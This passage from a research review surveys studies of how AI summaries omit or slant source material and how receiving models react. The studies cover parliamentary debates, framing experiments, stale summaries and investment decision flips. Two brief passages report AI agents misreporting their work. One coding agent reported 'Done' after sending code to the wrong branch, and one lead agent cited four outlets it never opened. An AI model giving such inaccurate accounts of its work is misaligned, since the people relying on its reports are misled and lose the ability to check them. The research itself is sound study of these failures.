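Here d measures how far the overall verdict is from one critic's opinions, and f combines the distances. The language model only had to put the result into words. With this method, weak models scored about as well as strong ones, which suggests that the weak models had struggled more with combining the opinions than with writing the summary.

The developer still has to decide how the formula treats minority opinions. If f adds the distances, seven critics who praise the pacing will outweigh three who dislike it. If f uses the largest distance, the program will select a verdict that isn't too far from any one critic. Either way, a developer can see the rule and change it, which is much harder when the rule is implicit in a model's writing. The reference summaries in this test came from staff at the review site Rotten Tomatoes, and people who write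 one-line verdicts may smooth over disagreements too.

### Speakers in parliamentary debates

*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) gives the most detailed account of whose material summaries leave out. In the study, five models summarized 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, which contained 1,242 speeches.

A summary can describe a debate well overall and still credit an argument to the wrong person, so the researchers checked each speaker separately. A different model read only the summary and reconstructed what each speaker had said. A program then scored how closely the reconstruction matched the meaning of the original speech. Speakers whom the summary ignored scored close to 0. In a check of 30 speakers, three people judged 96 percent of the reconstructions accurate.

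Speaking order made a large difference. The researchers fitted a curve to each model's scores, and the curves imply these averages when a model summarized a whole debate in one step:

| Summarizer | Opening speaker | Middle speaker | Closing speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
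| Gemma 3 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

The Claude models represented opening speakers best. The small open models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3, did slightly better with closing speakers and left out many middle speakers entirely. GPT-5 represented speakers most evenly across positions. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention had no significant effect on the order bias.

Dividing the work helped. In the most effective version, the model summarized each speech under headings such as issue, position, argument and proposal. It then combined these summaries heading by heading and wrote the final summary from the results. For Sonnet 4, this raised the implied score of a middle speaker from 0.17 to 0.26 but lowered that of an opening speaker from 0.46 to 0.38. Cunningham and colleagues note that an earlier study found such layered summaries better only for scientific papers and worse for every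 other kind of text. They suggest that the layers have to follow real divisions in the source.

A member's language affected the summaries less than order did, but summarizing in layers mostly didn't remove the language effect. Members who spoke languages with less text online were represented less accurately, even when the models worked from the Parliament's official English translations. Those translations often went through a third language first, so some of the loss may have occurred before the speeches reached any model.

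The clearest sign of a one-sided default is that summaries by the Claude models included more of what left-of-center parties said than of what other parties did. Phi-4 showed a similar tilt once layering had reduced its order bias. The difference came from omission, not misstatement.

This is still weak evidence of a political preference. The analysis adjusted for speaking order but not for the length of a speech, its language or how concrete its proposals were, and parties may differ in all of these. The researchers also had no human-written summaries of the same debates, so it is unclear whether parliamentary reporters would show the same tilt.

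### Why summaries lose the material they do

One proposed explanation is that models treat frequency as a sign of importance, so they keep points made by many people and drop those made only once. The consultation results partly fit this. Unusual opinions did score lower, but so did opinions whose holders believed they were in a minority, and these were often close to the mainstream in meaning. Fewer than one in ten of the opinions in the two groups combined belonged to both. Frequency can hardly explain why ordinary opinions scored lower. The researchers suggest that people who felt alone in their views wrote less confidently, with phrases such as "I'm not sure", and that models skip hesitant statements. Neither the consultation study nor the film study tested the effect of frequency directly by keeping an opinion's wording fixed and changing only how many people expressed it.

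The same tendency could cause problems in the pump case. A 10-K may mention growth on forty pages and the expiring contract on one, and the notes may describe the contract in cautious legal language.

Researchers have done more to test the effect of *position* in the source. Claude and Phi-4 favored opposite ends of the same European Parliament debates. The first speakers are often the members responsible for the proposal, so a fair summary might well give them more space, but their importance can't be the whole explanation when the two models differed on the same debates. Alessa and colleagues also found a small effect. They divided each source into thirds and scored how close each third was to the summary, with 1 meaning the same meaning. In 5.94 percent of cases, the first third scored more than 0.05 higher than the middle third. Many reviews name the product and give a verdict in the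 first lines, though, so a good summary would often resemble the beginning.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found no meaningful effect of order. The sources probably account for the difference. Many people make the same point in a consultation, so a theme appears throughout the input. A speech in a debate appears only once, so a model that neglects that part of the input will leave it out of the summary. A customer note near the back of an annual report is more like the speech, since it also tends to appear only once.

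*Training data* is a third possible explanation. Models learn from headlines, which favor the dramatic, and from abstracts, which favor the main result over its limits. Pastorino and Moosavi came closest to testing this explanation. They compared ordinary models with versions given extra training on the BBC's one-sentence summaries, and the versions with extra training had framing rates about 8 to 19 percentage points lower. Within a family of related models, the larger versions also framed slightly less, even though large models framed more overall. Both results suggest that training matters more than size. But because the BBC training went with less framing, they don't support the simple idea that exposure to news writing makes a model dramatic. None of these studies tested whether abstracts teach models to overgeneralize.

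Zyskind's experiment points to a different cause, at least for overstated research. The models often had the right answer but didn't report it. When asked to check the full papers separately, they recognized most of their own overstatements. Zyskind then had a program assemble a fixed answer from the model's own judgment and its separate checks of the cited papers. This raised GPT-6 Astra's rate of plainly reporting open questions from 8 to 95 percent. If the model had misunderstood the papers, the problem would have been harder to fix. The information is lost between the model's judgment and its ordinary answer, so a direct question can recover what a request for a general account leaves out.

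### A missing collision and its readers

Long sources and length limits can't explain every omission. In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (2026), Sim, Eiger and Kohno asked for summaries of very simple videos. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) describes one, a 25-second animated clip in which a red car turns at a junction and hits a pedestrian, who gets up and walks over to the driver. The researchers asked two consumer AI systems for factual, neutral summaries of this clip and a nearly identical one. Of the 20 summaries, 19 did not mention the collision.

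The count doesn't show whether the systems missed the collision or detected it and left it out. Only leaving it out would be a choice about emphasis, though the reader gets an account of an uneventful drive in both cases. Two similar clips are also too few to establish a general tendency to make events sound milder.

A broader test, *Can LLMs Create Legally Relevant Summaries and Analyses of Videos?* (2025), found frequent but less extreme losses. Reviewers rated AI summaries of 120 clips and found that 64.2 percent included every legally relevant event and 55 percent contained no invented facts. They rated 28.3 percent as low quality, meaning that key facts were missing or that inventions drastically changed the meaning.

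Sim and colleagues also tested how a misleading summary affects the memory of people who have seen the source. Participants watched a video of a car hitting a pedestrian, read an accurate or misleading AI-generated summary, and then took a memory test. Accuracy was 84 percent after the accurate summary and 45 percent after the misleading one, according to Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026). Khusainov (2026), in the Russian outlet *Medical Insider*, reports that the effect occurred whether readers believed a person or an AI had written the text.

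The misleading summaries got a detail wrong, so this part of the study measured the effect of false statements. It doesn't show that leaving out the collision would make people forget it. Misleading summaries also don't always have such a large effect. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation* describes another experiment in which people who read a misleading summary had only slightly more false memories than those who didn't, a difference small enough to be chance. Talking with a misleading chatbot had a stronger effect.

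Everyone in Sim and colleagues' experiment had watched the video, yet more than half of those who read the misleading summary answered incorrectly. This matters because organizations often rely on a person who knows the source to catch errors in an AI summary.

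## How language models react to wording and partial evidence

A slanted summary can do harm only if the receiver responds to the slant. In 2026 several research groups ran framing experiments on language models. Others tested how models handle true but irrelevant facts, and whether they check a summary when they can.

### Equivalent wordings, different choices

The largest effect comes from a voting game in Wang and Zhang's *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026). They asked 82 models to choose A or B as one voter among many. Anyone who chooses A survives, while those who choose B survive only if at least half of the voters choose B. One wording described the individual's position, in which A is safe and B is fatal if too few others choose it. The other described the group's position, in which those who chose B die if most people choose A, and everyone lives if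 most choose B. The models chose B in 4.3 percent of responses to the first wording and 68.8 percent of those to the second.

If refusals count as a third decision, the total variation distance between the two sets of responses is 0.69, compared with 0.50 for the students in the disease problem. The three Mistral models never chose B under the first wording and always chose it under the second. The 14 Claude models often refused, but they did the same whenever they answered. The three DeepSeek models' rate of choosing B rose only from 25 to 35 percent.

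Both versions describe the same rules, but readers of the first have to infer that a majority for B would save everyone, and readers of the second have to infer that choosing A guarantees survival. The experiment therefore mixes equivalence framing with emphasis framing. The wording might also be useful evidence about how others will vote, since a voter who expects them to read the second version and find B appealing has less reason to fear choosing B.

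In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) let models read more before deciding, which is closer to the orchestrator's situation. Each of the four scenarios offered a safe option and a gamble, as in the disease problem, and had a gain wording and a loss wording. Seven cards gave further details about the options, such as cost, timing and the worst case, and the researchers set how many a model could open. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model chose the safe option under gain wording than under loss wording.

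| Model | No cards | Up to 2 cards | Up to 3 cards | Up to 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

Reading more cards usually narrowed the gap between the two wordings, but for Qwen3 and GPT-4o-mini the gap widened again between two cards and four. It's also unclear whether the cards made any model less sensitive to wording. Most of the details on the cards counted against the gamble. Models without cards tended to gamble under loss wording, so reasons to avoid the gamble would shrink the gap even if the wording had as much influence as before. The cards also described outcomes both as things kept and as things lost.

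Paraphrases that kept the same gain or loss wording changed the no-card gap by up to 50 points, depending on the model. Most of the gap that remained in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o after they opened cards came from a single scenario, an outbreak in which 400 people would die for certain. This scenario closely resembles the original disease problem, which may have been in the models' training data. Testing a model on one scenario in one wording can therefore give very misleading results.

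In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) asked seven models for advice on 240 scenarios they had written about health, money, careers and legal disputes. One scenario was about whether to put $8,000 of $20,000 in savings into a friend's startup. One version of it gave a 60 percent chance of a positive financial outcome, and another described the same odds as a 40 percent chance of not getting one. The models answered yes, no or uncertain.

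The answer differed between the two wordings in 32.4 percent of cases. Only 0.63 percent were reversals between yes and no. About 60 percent of the changes were from "uncertain" under gain wording to "no" under loss wording. In the pump case, such a change could decide whether the orchestrator opens the filing or drops the company.

Some answers would have changed anyway, because a model can respond differently to the same text twice. In a follow-up with three of the models, answers differed 7.1 percent of the time when the wording was repeated and 34.3 percent of the time when it changed. Stating both probabilities in one sentence reduced the second figure to 6.7 percent, about the same as repeating the wording. Telling the models to look past the wording reduced it only to 22.8 percent.

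### When reasoning protects a model

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, reached a more reassuring result. They gave 20 models choices between gambles and found that *reasoning models*, trained to work through problems step by step, were largely insensitive to gain and loss framing, while conversational models were highly sensitive to it. The reasoning models included GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

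Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of models. Chandramouli and Gernand tested no reasoning models and switched off thinking in Gemini 2.5 Flash, so their large gaps fit what Ge and colleagues found in conversational models. But Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which changed their advice in 33.4 and 32.6 percent of cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate fell to 14.1 percent in the follow-up, which used more conversational prompts and only 32 scenarios. Even so, Gemini 2.5 Pro looks insensitive in one study and sensitive in another.

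The tasks probably explain much of the rest. One of Ge and colleagues' three pairs offered a choice between an 80 percent chance of 5,000 and a certain 3,500, as winnings in the gain version and as losses in the loss version. This isn't equivalence framing, because winning 3,500 and losing 3,500 are different outcomes. A model can also calculate which option is better. The gamble averages 4,000, so it is the better choice for winnings and the worse one for losses.

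The researchers scored consistency as follows, then averaged over the choices:

frame consistency = 1 − |p(gain) − (1 − p(loss))|

Here p is the share of responses that choose a given option, such as the gamble. A model that always gambles for winnings and never for losses scores 1, as it should. But a high score can't rule out the classic framing effect, because a model that always takes the certain winnings and always gambles to avoid a certain loss also scores 1, and that is the pattern Tversky and Kahneman found in people. The better evidence is that the leading reasoning models' choices correlated at 0.86 or higher with those of an agent that always maximizes its average payoff. The models were evidently doing the arithmetic, or something equivalent.

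The two programs in the disease problem have the same average outcome, and the startup prompt gives a probability but no payoffs, so arithmetic can't settle either choice. A model can reason at length about such a choice and still have little but the description to base its answer on. A pair of options with equal averages would have tested this explanation directly, but Ge and colleagues didn't include one.

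Wang and Zhang's voting game offers some support for it. Choosing A guarantees survival under both wordings, so a model that puts its own survival first can work out an answer that doesn't depend on the wording. The gap between the wordings was about 76 points in responses without thinking and 25 points in those with thinking. The comparison was exploratory, and the two groups of responses may have come from different models.

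Extra thinking doesn't remove every bias. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) gave models up to 8,192 tokens of thinking on 30 short problems covering six biases, including framing. Only *anchoring*, the pull of an initial number on a later estimate, appeared in the direction seen in people. Telling the models to restate the initial number before answering reduced anchoring on all five problems that tested it. No amount of extra thinking reduced it on all five. With so few problems, the improvement could be due to chance. A worker that opens its summary with management's own valuation of the company gives the orchestrator an initial number that could anchor its estimate.

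### The same facts with a different emphasis

Summarizers have more freedom to choose what to emphasize than to swap equivalent phrases. Hwang and colleagues tested how emphasis affects models' decisions in moral dilemmas, medical triage, American Supreme Court cases and conflicts between personal obligations. They first recorded which of two options a model preferred, then rewrote the case to favor the other option by stressing the values behind it, describing its effects as immediate, or making it more vivid. On average, the rewrites changed 28.6 percent of decisions.

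Paraphrases with no intended slant also changed many decisions. The ranges below cover the averages for the three main models, all of them open and small (7 to 8 billion parameters).

| What the rewrite stressed | Decisions changed by the rewrite | Decisions changed by a paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Values behind the other option | 36.3–47.2% | 18.0–21.5% |
| Immediate rather than distant effects | 23.0–37.9% | 15.9–23.3% |
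| Vivid detail | 8.6–17.4% | 11.3–18.5% |

Stressing values roughly doubled the number of changes, while vivid detail had no more effect than a paraphrase. So a good part of the 28.6 percent comes from the models' instability rather than from framing. The figures also come from framing that deliberately pushed against the model's first choice. A careless summary would sometimes favor the choice the model was going to make anyway, so it would not change the result.

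Some of the rewrites arguably change the facts they were meant to preserve. In one, a post with "harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate", which drops the claim that the ideology is harmful. A receiver that changes its decision after this edit may be responding sensibly to a weaker claim. Hwang and colleagues report the same broad patterns in larger and closed models, so the sensitivity to wording isn't limited to small models.

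### True statements that don't answer the question

A summary can also mislead with a fact that is accurate but about something else, such as the right company in the wrong year. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MISLEADQA*, built 959 multiple-choice questions to measure this. A typical question asks for a state's minimum wage on a certain date. The model might then see one of three statements:

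- **Correct:** the true wage for that state and date.
- **True but inapplicable:** the true wage for another year or another state.
- **False but applicable:** the wage from the inapplicable statement, wrongly assigned to the state and date in the question.

Both misleading statements point to the same wrong answer, so their effects can be compared directly. The researchers looked only at questions that a model answered correctly with no statement. The true but inapplicable statement led models to the wrong answer on 29.3 percent of these questions, and the false one did so on 75.4 percent.

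One of the six models, OLMo-2-13B, raised the first figure considerably by following inapplicable statements 72.8 percent of the time, compared with an average of 20.6 percent for the other five. All six were open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and any reasoning mode was switched off. But the test was easier than a real pipeline in two ways. The models could already answer the questions unaided, whereas an orchestrator has no prior information about an unpublished contract. Each statement also named its year and place. A summary that shortens "12 percent of revenue in 2023" to "12 percent of revenue" removes the only clue that the figure is out of date.

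When the correct statement was added, models followed the inapplicable statement in only 0.9 percent of cases but still followed the false one in 21 percent. The error rate with a false statement was 38.1 percent when the false statement came first and 3.9 percent when the correct one did. Omission is therefore the main danger with a summarizer that writes only true sentences. For example, an old customer figure does little damage when the current one appears beside it, but much more when the current one is left out.

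When Wang and colleagues asked models directly whether a statement applied, the models recognized inapplicable statements only 62.4 percent of the time. Recognition helped, but models that had judged a statement inapplicable still chose the wrong answer to the separate question 20.3 percent of the time. The researchers also told models to use only applicable statements and otherwise abstain. When the models saw only an inapplicable statement, this instruction cut wrong answers from 29.3 to 15.1 percent, but correct answers fell from 56.8 to 7 percent because the models mostly abstained, as instructed. In a pipeline, abstaining could be useful if it led the orchestrator to reopen the source.

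Giving a model evidence for both sides may not be enough to prevent a one-sided verdict. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) tested four models as judges of factual claims and let them choose a neutral verdict when the evidence conflicted or was insufficient. All four still sometimes chose a side when they had evidence for both. They made a similar error when evidence was missing, so conflict may not be the cause. Searching again can supply missing evidence, but it won't help a judge that already has both sides and ignores one.

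### Whether receivers check a summary against its source

In *What Can't Jev Decide?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models both a description and the original to compare it with, whereas the earlier tests gave only the description. Jev is a commercial model that makes quick decisions inside agent systems. It reads a situation and a list of options and returns probabilities without writing any reasoning.

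The researchers wrote logs in which users joined and left projects, then asked Jev which projects one user belonged to at the end. With a correct one-line summary added to the log, Jev was always right. They then gave it a *stale* summary, which left out the user's last change. When the options included the outdated answer, Jev chose it 61 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the log, even though the log contradicted the summary. The rate rose from 68 percent in logs of 1,000 tokens to 93 percent in logs of 20,000.

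Asking Jev whether the summary was correct helped only somewhat. It rejected 62 percent of stale summaries, but at most 7 percent when the log was 16,000 to 20,000 tokens long and the summary had missed one of two changes. Jev's confidence also gave little warning of errors caused by stale summaries. On a scale where 1 means confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones and 0.5 is chance, Jev scored 0.83 for its own mistakes but 0.53 for mistakes that came from a stale summary. A developer who sends only low-confidence decisions to a stronger model would therefore miss most of the errors that a summary introduced.

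Models that write out their reasoning were much better at rejecting stale summaries. When asked to look for errors on logs of up to 8,000 tokens, Qwen3.8-27B rejected 74 percent of stale summaries when it answered at once and 95 percent when it could think first. It detected the error less reliably when its task was to answer the original question. With a stale summary in view, the thinking version answered correctly 83 percent of the time, compared with at least 96 percent with no summary.

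### Frontier agents as receivers

Agents built on much stronger models also rarely checked each other's claims. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 2,500 recorded runs in which agents worked together on legal, commercial, security and other tasks. The models included Opus 5, Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6. The study found no case in which an agent reopened a document or repeated a query to test another agent's factual claim, though agents sometimes redid a calculation.

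In one run, a lead agent received passages that a second agent had quoted from websites. The lead agent filed its answer with the note "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" but had not opened any of the sites. Because the second agent had chosen both the sites and the passages, the four quotations were weaker support than four sources the lead agent had found itself.

The study's design explains some of this. The agents represented different people or organizations and held private documents, and in some tasks only one of them could browse the web. An orchestrator in a single firm often has access to the source, so it might check more. But access alone wouldn't guarantee a better decision. One shopping agent in the study detected a conflict between a merchant's claim of an 18-day wait for stock and a warehouse list showing units available, but still abandoned the purchase.

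Reports that contain real evidence can be especially hard to doubt. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged some code, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But the agent had sent the work to the wrong branch, so the person who requested it never received it. Rerunning the tests would not have revealed the mistake.

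Strong models also differ widely in confirmation bias, the tendency to favor what fits an existing belief. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) measured this bias in agents that could search for information. The effect was indistinguishable from zero in Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, about 15 percentage points in the older and smaller Haiku 4.5, and 42 points in GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's general ability is therefore a poor guide to how it will treat a one-sided summary. A firm that replaces its orchestrator with another developer's model could change how much influence its worker agents have, even if their summaries stay the same.

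## How often a summary changes the decision

The framing experiments mostly used texts that researchers had written to test a receiver. An ordinary summary, which a model writes without trying to persuade anyone, might influence a receiver much less. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured this in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, using documents similar to those in the pump case. They had models judge companies from the full documents and again from short summaries, then counted how often the judgment changed.

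### Company reports at 4 percent of their length

The documents came from companies in the S&P 100, an index of large American companies, and covered the first three quarters of fiscal 2025. Three hundred were sections of quarterly reports in which managers discuss the company's results. Another 297 were transcripts of earnings calls, where executives present results and take questions from analysts. A summarizer condensed each document into 20 bullet points, about 4 percent of its original length.

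Two inexpensive models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, served as receivers. Each estimated how the document should change an investor's expectations for the stock over the next quarter. It gave one probability each to a return below −5 percent ("bear"), a return above 5 percent ("bull") and anything in between ("neutral"). The researchers averaged three readings and took the most probable label as the decision. The *decision flip rate* is the share of documents for which the summary leads to a different decision than the source:

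flip rate = documents with a changed decision / all documents

Some decisions would change on a second reading anyway, so Lee and colleagues also had each receiver reread the full source and counted the changes. The rate of these changes, called the *rereading floor*, averaged 7.0 percent for quarterly reports and 5.7 percent for earnings calls.

GPT-5.4 mini wrote the main set of summaries from a plain prompt that asked for the 20 most material facts. These summaries flipped the decision for 31.5 percent of the reports and 24.9 percent of the calls. Subtracting the floor leaves 24.5 and 19.2 percentage points, a rough estimate of how often the summaries themselves changed the decision.

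| What the receiver read | Flips, quarterly reports | Flips, earnings calls |
|---|---|---|
| The full source again (rereading floor) | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| Summary from a plain prompt | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| Summaries of separate chunks, joined together | 30.1% | 29.8% |
| Merged summary from two models | 25.6% | 21.7% |
| Summary from a prompt asking for caveats and comparisons | 21.2% | 22.1% |
| Source with low-information words deleted | 49.8% | 59.7% |

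The average floor combines two different rates. The spread that Lee and colleagues report implies that, on the quarterly reports, one model changed its decision after a second reading about 3 percent of the time and the other about 11 percent. Plain summaries flipped 33.0 percent of Gemini's decisions and 29.9 percent of Haiku's, so even the less stable model changed its decision more than twice as often after a summary as after a second reading.

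Deleting words was by far the worst method. Haiku's decisions from earnings calls shortened this way differed from its decisions from the original calls 68.7 percent of the time, about as often as if it had picked one of the three labels at random.

The receivers' beliefs moved less than one might expect from the flip rates. For the plain summaries of quarterly reports, the average total variation distance from the source was 0.153, compared with 0.050 for rereading. A shift of that size changes the decision only if another label was already fairly close to the top one. The flip rate also counts a step from neutral to bull the same as a reversal from bear to bull. But if a pipeline acts only on the top label, a small shift in belief can determine whether it buys a stock or ignores it.

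### Summarizers that tilt in different directions

Lee and colleagues gave the plain prompt to four summarizers. All four flipped decisions at more than twice the rate of the rereading floor, but some pushed decisions about companies toward "bear" and others toward "bull".

On average, two summarizers led to the same decision for only 75 percent of the documents, even though the source, the prompt and the receiver stayed the same. Some of the disagreement is noise, because the receiver can decide differently when it rereads the same summary. The rest is direct evidence of framing power wherever both summaries were true to the source. Nobody had asked these models to favor a side, so a summarizer that was trying to could presumably have a larger effect.

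A consistent tilt would be a bigger problem for an investment firm than the flip rate alone, because the errors would add up across its portfolio. Merging the summaries of two models reduced flips from 31.5 to 25.6 percent for the quarterly reports, as one would expect if part of the error is specific to each model. But the evidence for the tilts comes from 100 large companies over three quarters, and a model that leans toward "bull" on these documents may not do so on others.

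### Missing caveats and comparisons

Lee and colleagues suspected that the summaries kept the main results but lost the details a reader needs to interpret them. To check, they had a language model split each source into single facts and sort the facts into three groups:

- **Headline:** a main signal for investors, such as a 14 percent rise in revenue.
- **Context:** a fact that changes how a headline should be read, such as a caveat, a comparison with the previous year or a one-time cause.
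- **Boilerplate:** general background and procedural text.

In the quarterly reports, context made up 25 percent of the facts in the sources but only 9 percent of those in the plain summaries. The drop was smaller in the earnings calls, which are shorter, so more of their facts fit into 20 bullets.

The researchers then added the missing context facts back to the summaries that had flipped a decision. For quarterly reports, this restored the source decision in 37 percent of cases. As a control, they added the same number of boilerplate facts, or of facts picked at random from the same report, which restored the decision in 16 to 19 percent of cases. Some decisions are so close to the boundary between two labels that almost any change can restore them. The gap of about 20 points is therefore a better measure of what context contributes than the full 37 percent. For earnings calls, context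 restored 33 percent of decisions and the controls restored 19 to 27 percent, a much less convincing gap.

The test is also partly circular, because the labeling prompt told the model to consider whether removing a fact would change how the receiver interpreted a headline. Facts labeled "context" were therefore partly selected for the effect the researchers then measured. They also didn't include a version that restored only the missing headline facts, so the test can't show whether losing caveats does more damage than losing headlines. In quarterly reports, 63 percent of the flips remained after context was added, even though the additions made the summaries longer than the limit allowed.

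A new prompt also helped. It told the summarizer to keep the comparison that gives a number its meaning, along with any caveat or opposing evidence that would materially change the interpretation. For quarterly reports, the flip rate fell from 31.5 to 21.2 percent, while the summaries stayed almost the same length. For earnings calls, it fell only from 24.9 to 22.1 percent, a difference small enough to be chance.

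Besides changing the treatment of caveats, the prompt told the summarizer that another model would make a bear, neutral or bull judgment from the bullets alone, and asked it to preserve the direction and confidence of that judgment. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from knowing what the summary was for, which would fit Sparck Jones's view that purpose matters most in summarizing. If so, the remedy is limited, because a worker often can't know every decision its summary will feed into. Even with this prompt, the flip rate for quarterly reports was still three times the rereading floor.

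### From an earnings call to a changed verdict

One of the earnings calls came from Lockheed Martin, the American defense company. Its executives discussed Golden Dome, a planned missile-defense system, as a business opportunity. They said the plans were fluid and the company couldn't yet put a number on the opportunity. They also discussed charges the company had taken on older helicopter and missile programs to reduce future risk, and warned that they couldn't rule out further problems.

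GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash each summarized the call using the prompt that asks for caveats. GPT's summary included the line "Munitions and Golden Dome are the main new upside" and left out the warning about the older programs. DeepSeek's summary included the warning and the charges. It described the opportunity as "unquantifiable until architecture and budget set" but added that Lockheed was well placed.

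Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite then judged all three texts. It chose "neutral" for both the full transcript and DeepSeek's summary, but "bull" for GPT's summary. An orchestrator that received GPT's summary would have had a reason to buy that it wouldn't have had from the transcript.

The line about Golden Dome is framing that borders on fabrication. The executives presented the program as an opportunity, but "main new upside" implies an estimate of its size, which they had declined to give. Leaving out the warning is a clearer example of selective omission. Each summary had 20 bullets, and the others may have differed too, so these differences may not be the only cause of the changed verdict. The case does show that asking for caveats in the prompt doesn't guarantee that the summarizer will keep them.

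### Whether the summarizer or the receiver matters more

A firm with a limited budget has to choose between a better summarizer and a better receiver, the model that reads the summaries. A study by He and colleagues tested both options on questions with known answers. On questions about long patient records, enlarging the summarizer from about 1 billion to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) raised accuracy by 60 percent. Enlarging the receiver from 70 billion to 405 billion parameters raised it by at most 12 percent. On questions about financial reports, the larger receiver added at most 1 percent. In an analysis of individual answers, the summarizer's model family mattered most, followed by its size and then the receiver's size.

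The two upgrades increase model size by similar multiples, but one starts from a very weak model and the other from a competent one. Enlarging the receiver brought little further benefit beyond some point between 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The results may therefore reflect how poor tiny summarizers are more than how little receivers matter. The task also depended mostly on the summarizer, which knew the question and had to find the relevant facts in a long record. A decision about whether to invest leaves much more for the receiver to weigh.

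Still, a better receiver often can't make up for the summarizers' errors. The summary contained a wrong answer in 36.3 percent of these errors and lacked some or all of the necessary information in the other 63.7 percent. One question asked where a patient's cancer had spread, and the correct answer was the brain, lungs, liver, heart, lymph nodes, muscles and bone. The summary mentioned the brain tumor and the lymph nodes but covered the other five sites with "multiple metastases".

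He and colleagues mainly used models from 2024 and early 2025, such as Qwen-2.5, Llama 3 and GPT-4o, few of them reasoning models. More recent tests also show that the summarizer matters, but they don't support a simple rule about size.

*SUMONE* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave one agent summaries of its own history written by different summarizers. The agent, built on the 35-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, did web research and fixed software bugs.

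| Who summarized the agent's history | Web research (score from 0 to 1) | Software problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (the agent kept everything) | 0.52 | 63% |
| The agent itself | 0.44 | 56% |
| A model with 2 billion parameters | 0.29 | 51% |
| The same small model after special training | 0.48 | 59% |

Without special training, the small model was clearly worse than the agent at summarizing, as expected from He and colleagues' results, but training made it better than the agent. During training, the researchers hid parts of an agent's history and had another model reconstruct them with the help of the small model's summary. They rewarded the small model more when the reconstruction was accurate and the summary was short. So a developer can improve a summarizer substantially without making it larger. But when the researchers ran the same agent model in two other software frameworks,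 the agent scored about the same with the trained summarizer's summaries as with its own.

A strong receiver doesn't necessarily make up for a weaker summarizer. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had agents reproduce machine-learning papers, a long task that forced them to condense their histories repeatedly. When Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the summaries instead of the agent's own model, Claude Opus 4.6 did about as well as before, but GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.59 to 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1, and GPT-5.3-Codex's fell from 0.38 to 0.18.

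Salle and colleagues suggest that Opus may have coped because Haiku comes from the same company. In a small test in *Recursive Language Models* (2025), GPT-5 did about equally well on 20 research questions whether GPT-5 or the much smaller GPT-5-nano wrote the summaries, which fits that idea. But He and colleagues found no advantage in pairing models from the same family. Salle and colleagues used only three papers with two runs each, so their explanation remains a guess.

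The strongest evidence for prioritizing the orchestrator over its subagents comes from Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* They paired an orchestrator of 8 billion parameters with subagents of 1.7, 8 or 32 billion and tested them on questions that required web searches, files and code. When the orchestrator could reason before acting, larger subagents made almost no difference, with accuracy of 23.0, 23.0 and 23.6 percent for the three sizes. Without that reasoning, accuracy rose with subagent size, from 7.9 to 12.7 to 13.3 percent. *Planner Matters!* (2026) describes a similar result for a system with a planner, an actor and a memory manager. Enlarging the planner helped most, and enlarging the memory manager helped least.

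Unlike He and colleagues' chain, Żywot and colleagues' orchestrator decided what to delegate and could send out another task after reading a result. When it reasoned first, it made fewer tool calls, 1.1 per question instead of 2.7, so the quality of the subagents had fewer chances to affect the answer. The subagents also searched and ran code, so the comparison isn't purely about summarizing.

The tests suggest that the summarizer matters most when the receiver must decide from one report on a source it never opens. Planning matters more when the receiver can direct the search. Model size alone gives little protection against a bad summary. Yang and colleagues tested quick decision models with 0.8 billion to 35 billion parameters. None could reliably tell a correct summary from an outdated one, and the larger models did no better than the smaller ones.

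### Whether a changed decision is a worse one

Stock returns over one quarter are very hard to predict, so the decision based on the full source may also be wrong, and some flips could be improvements. The flip rate is therefore the right measure of framing power, meaning how much a summary influences the receiver, but it doesn't measure harm.

Lee and colleagues report one test against actual returns, in a commercial forecasting product. They scored forecasts by how well the predicted ranking of companies matched their ranking by returns in the next quarter. Forecasts from plain summaries scored about 12 percent lower than forecasts from the full documents, judging by the reported ratios. Forecasts from summaries selected by an auditing agent scored 8.3 percent higher than those from the full documents.

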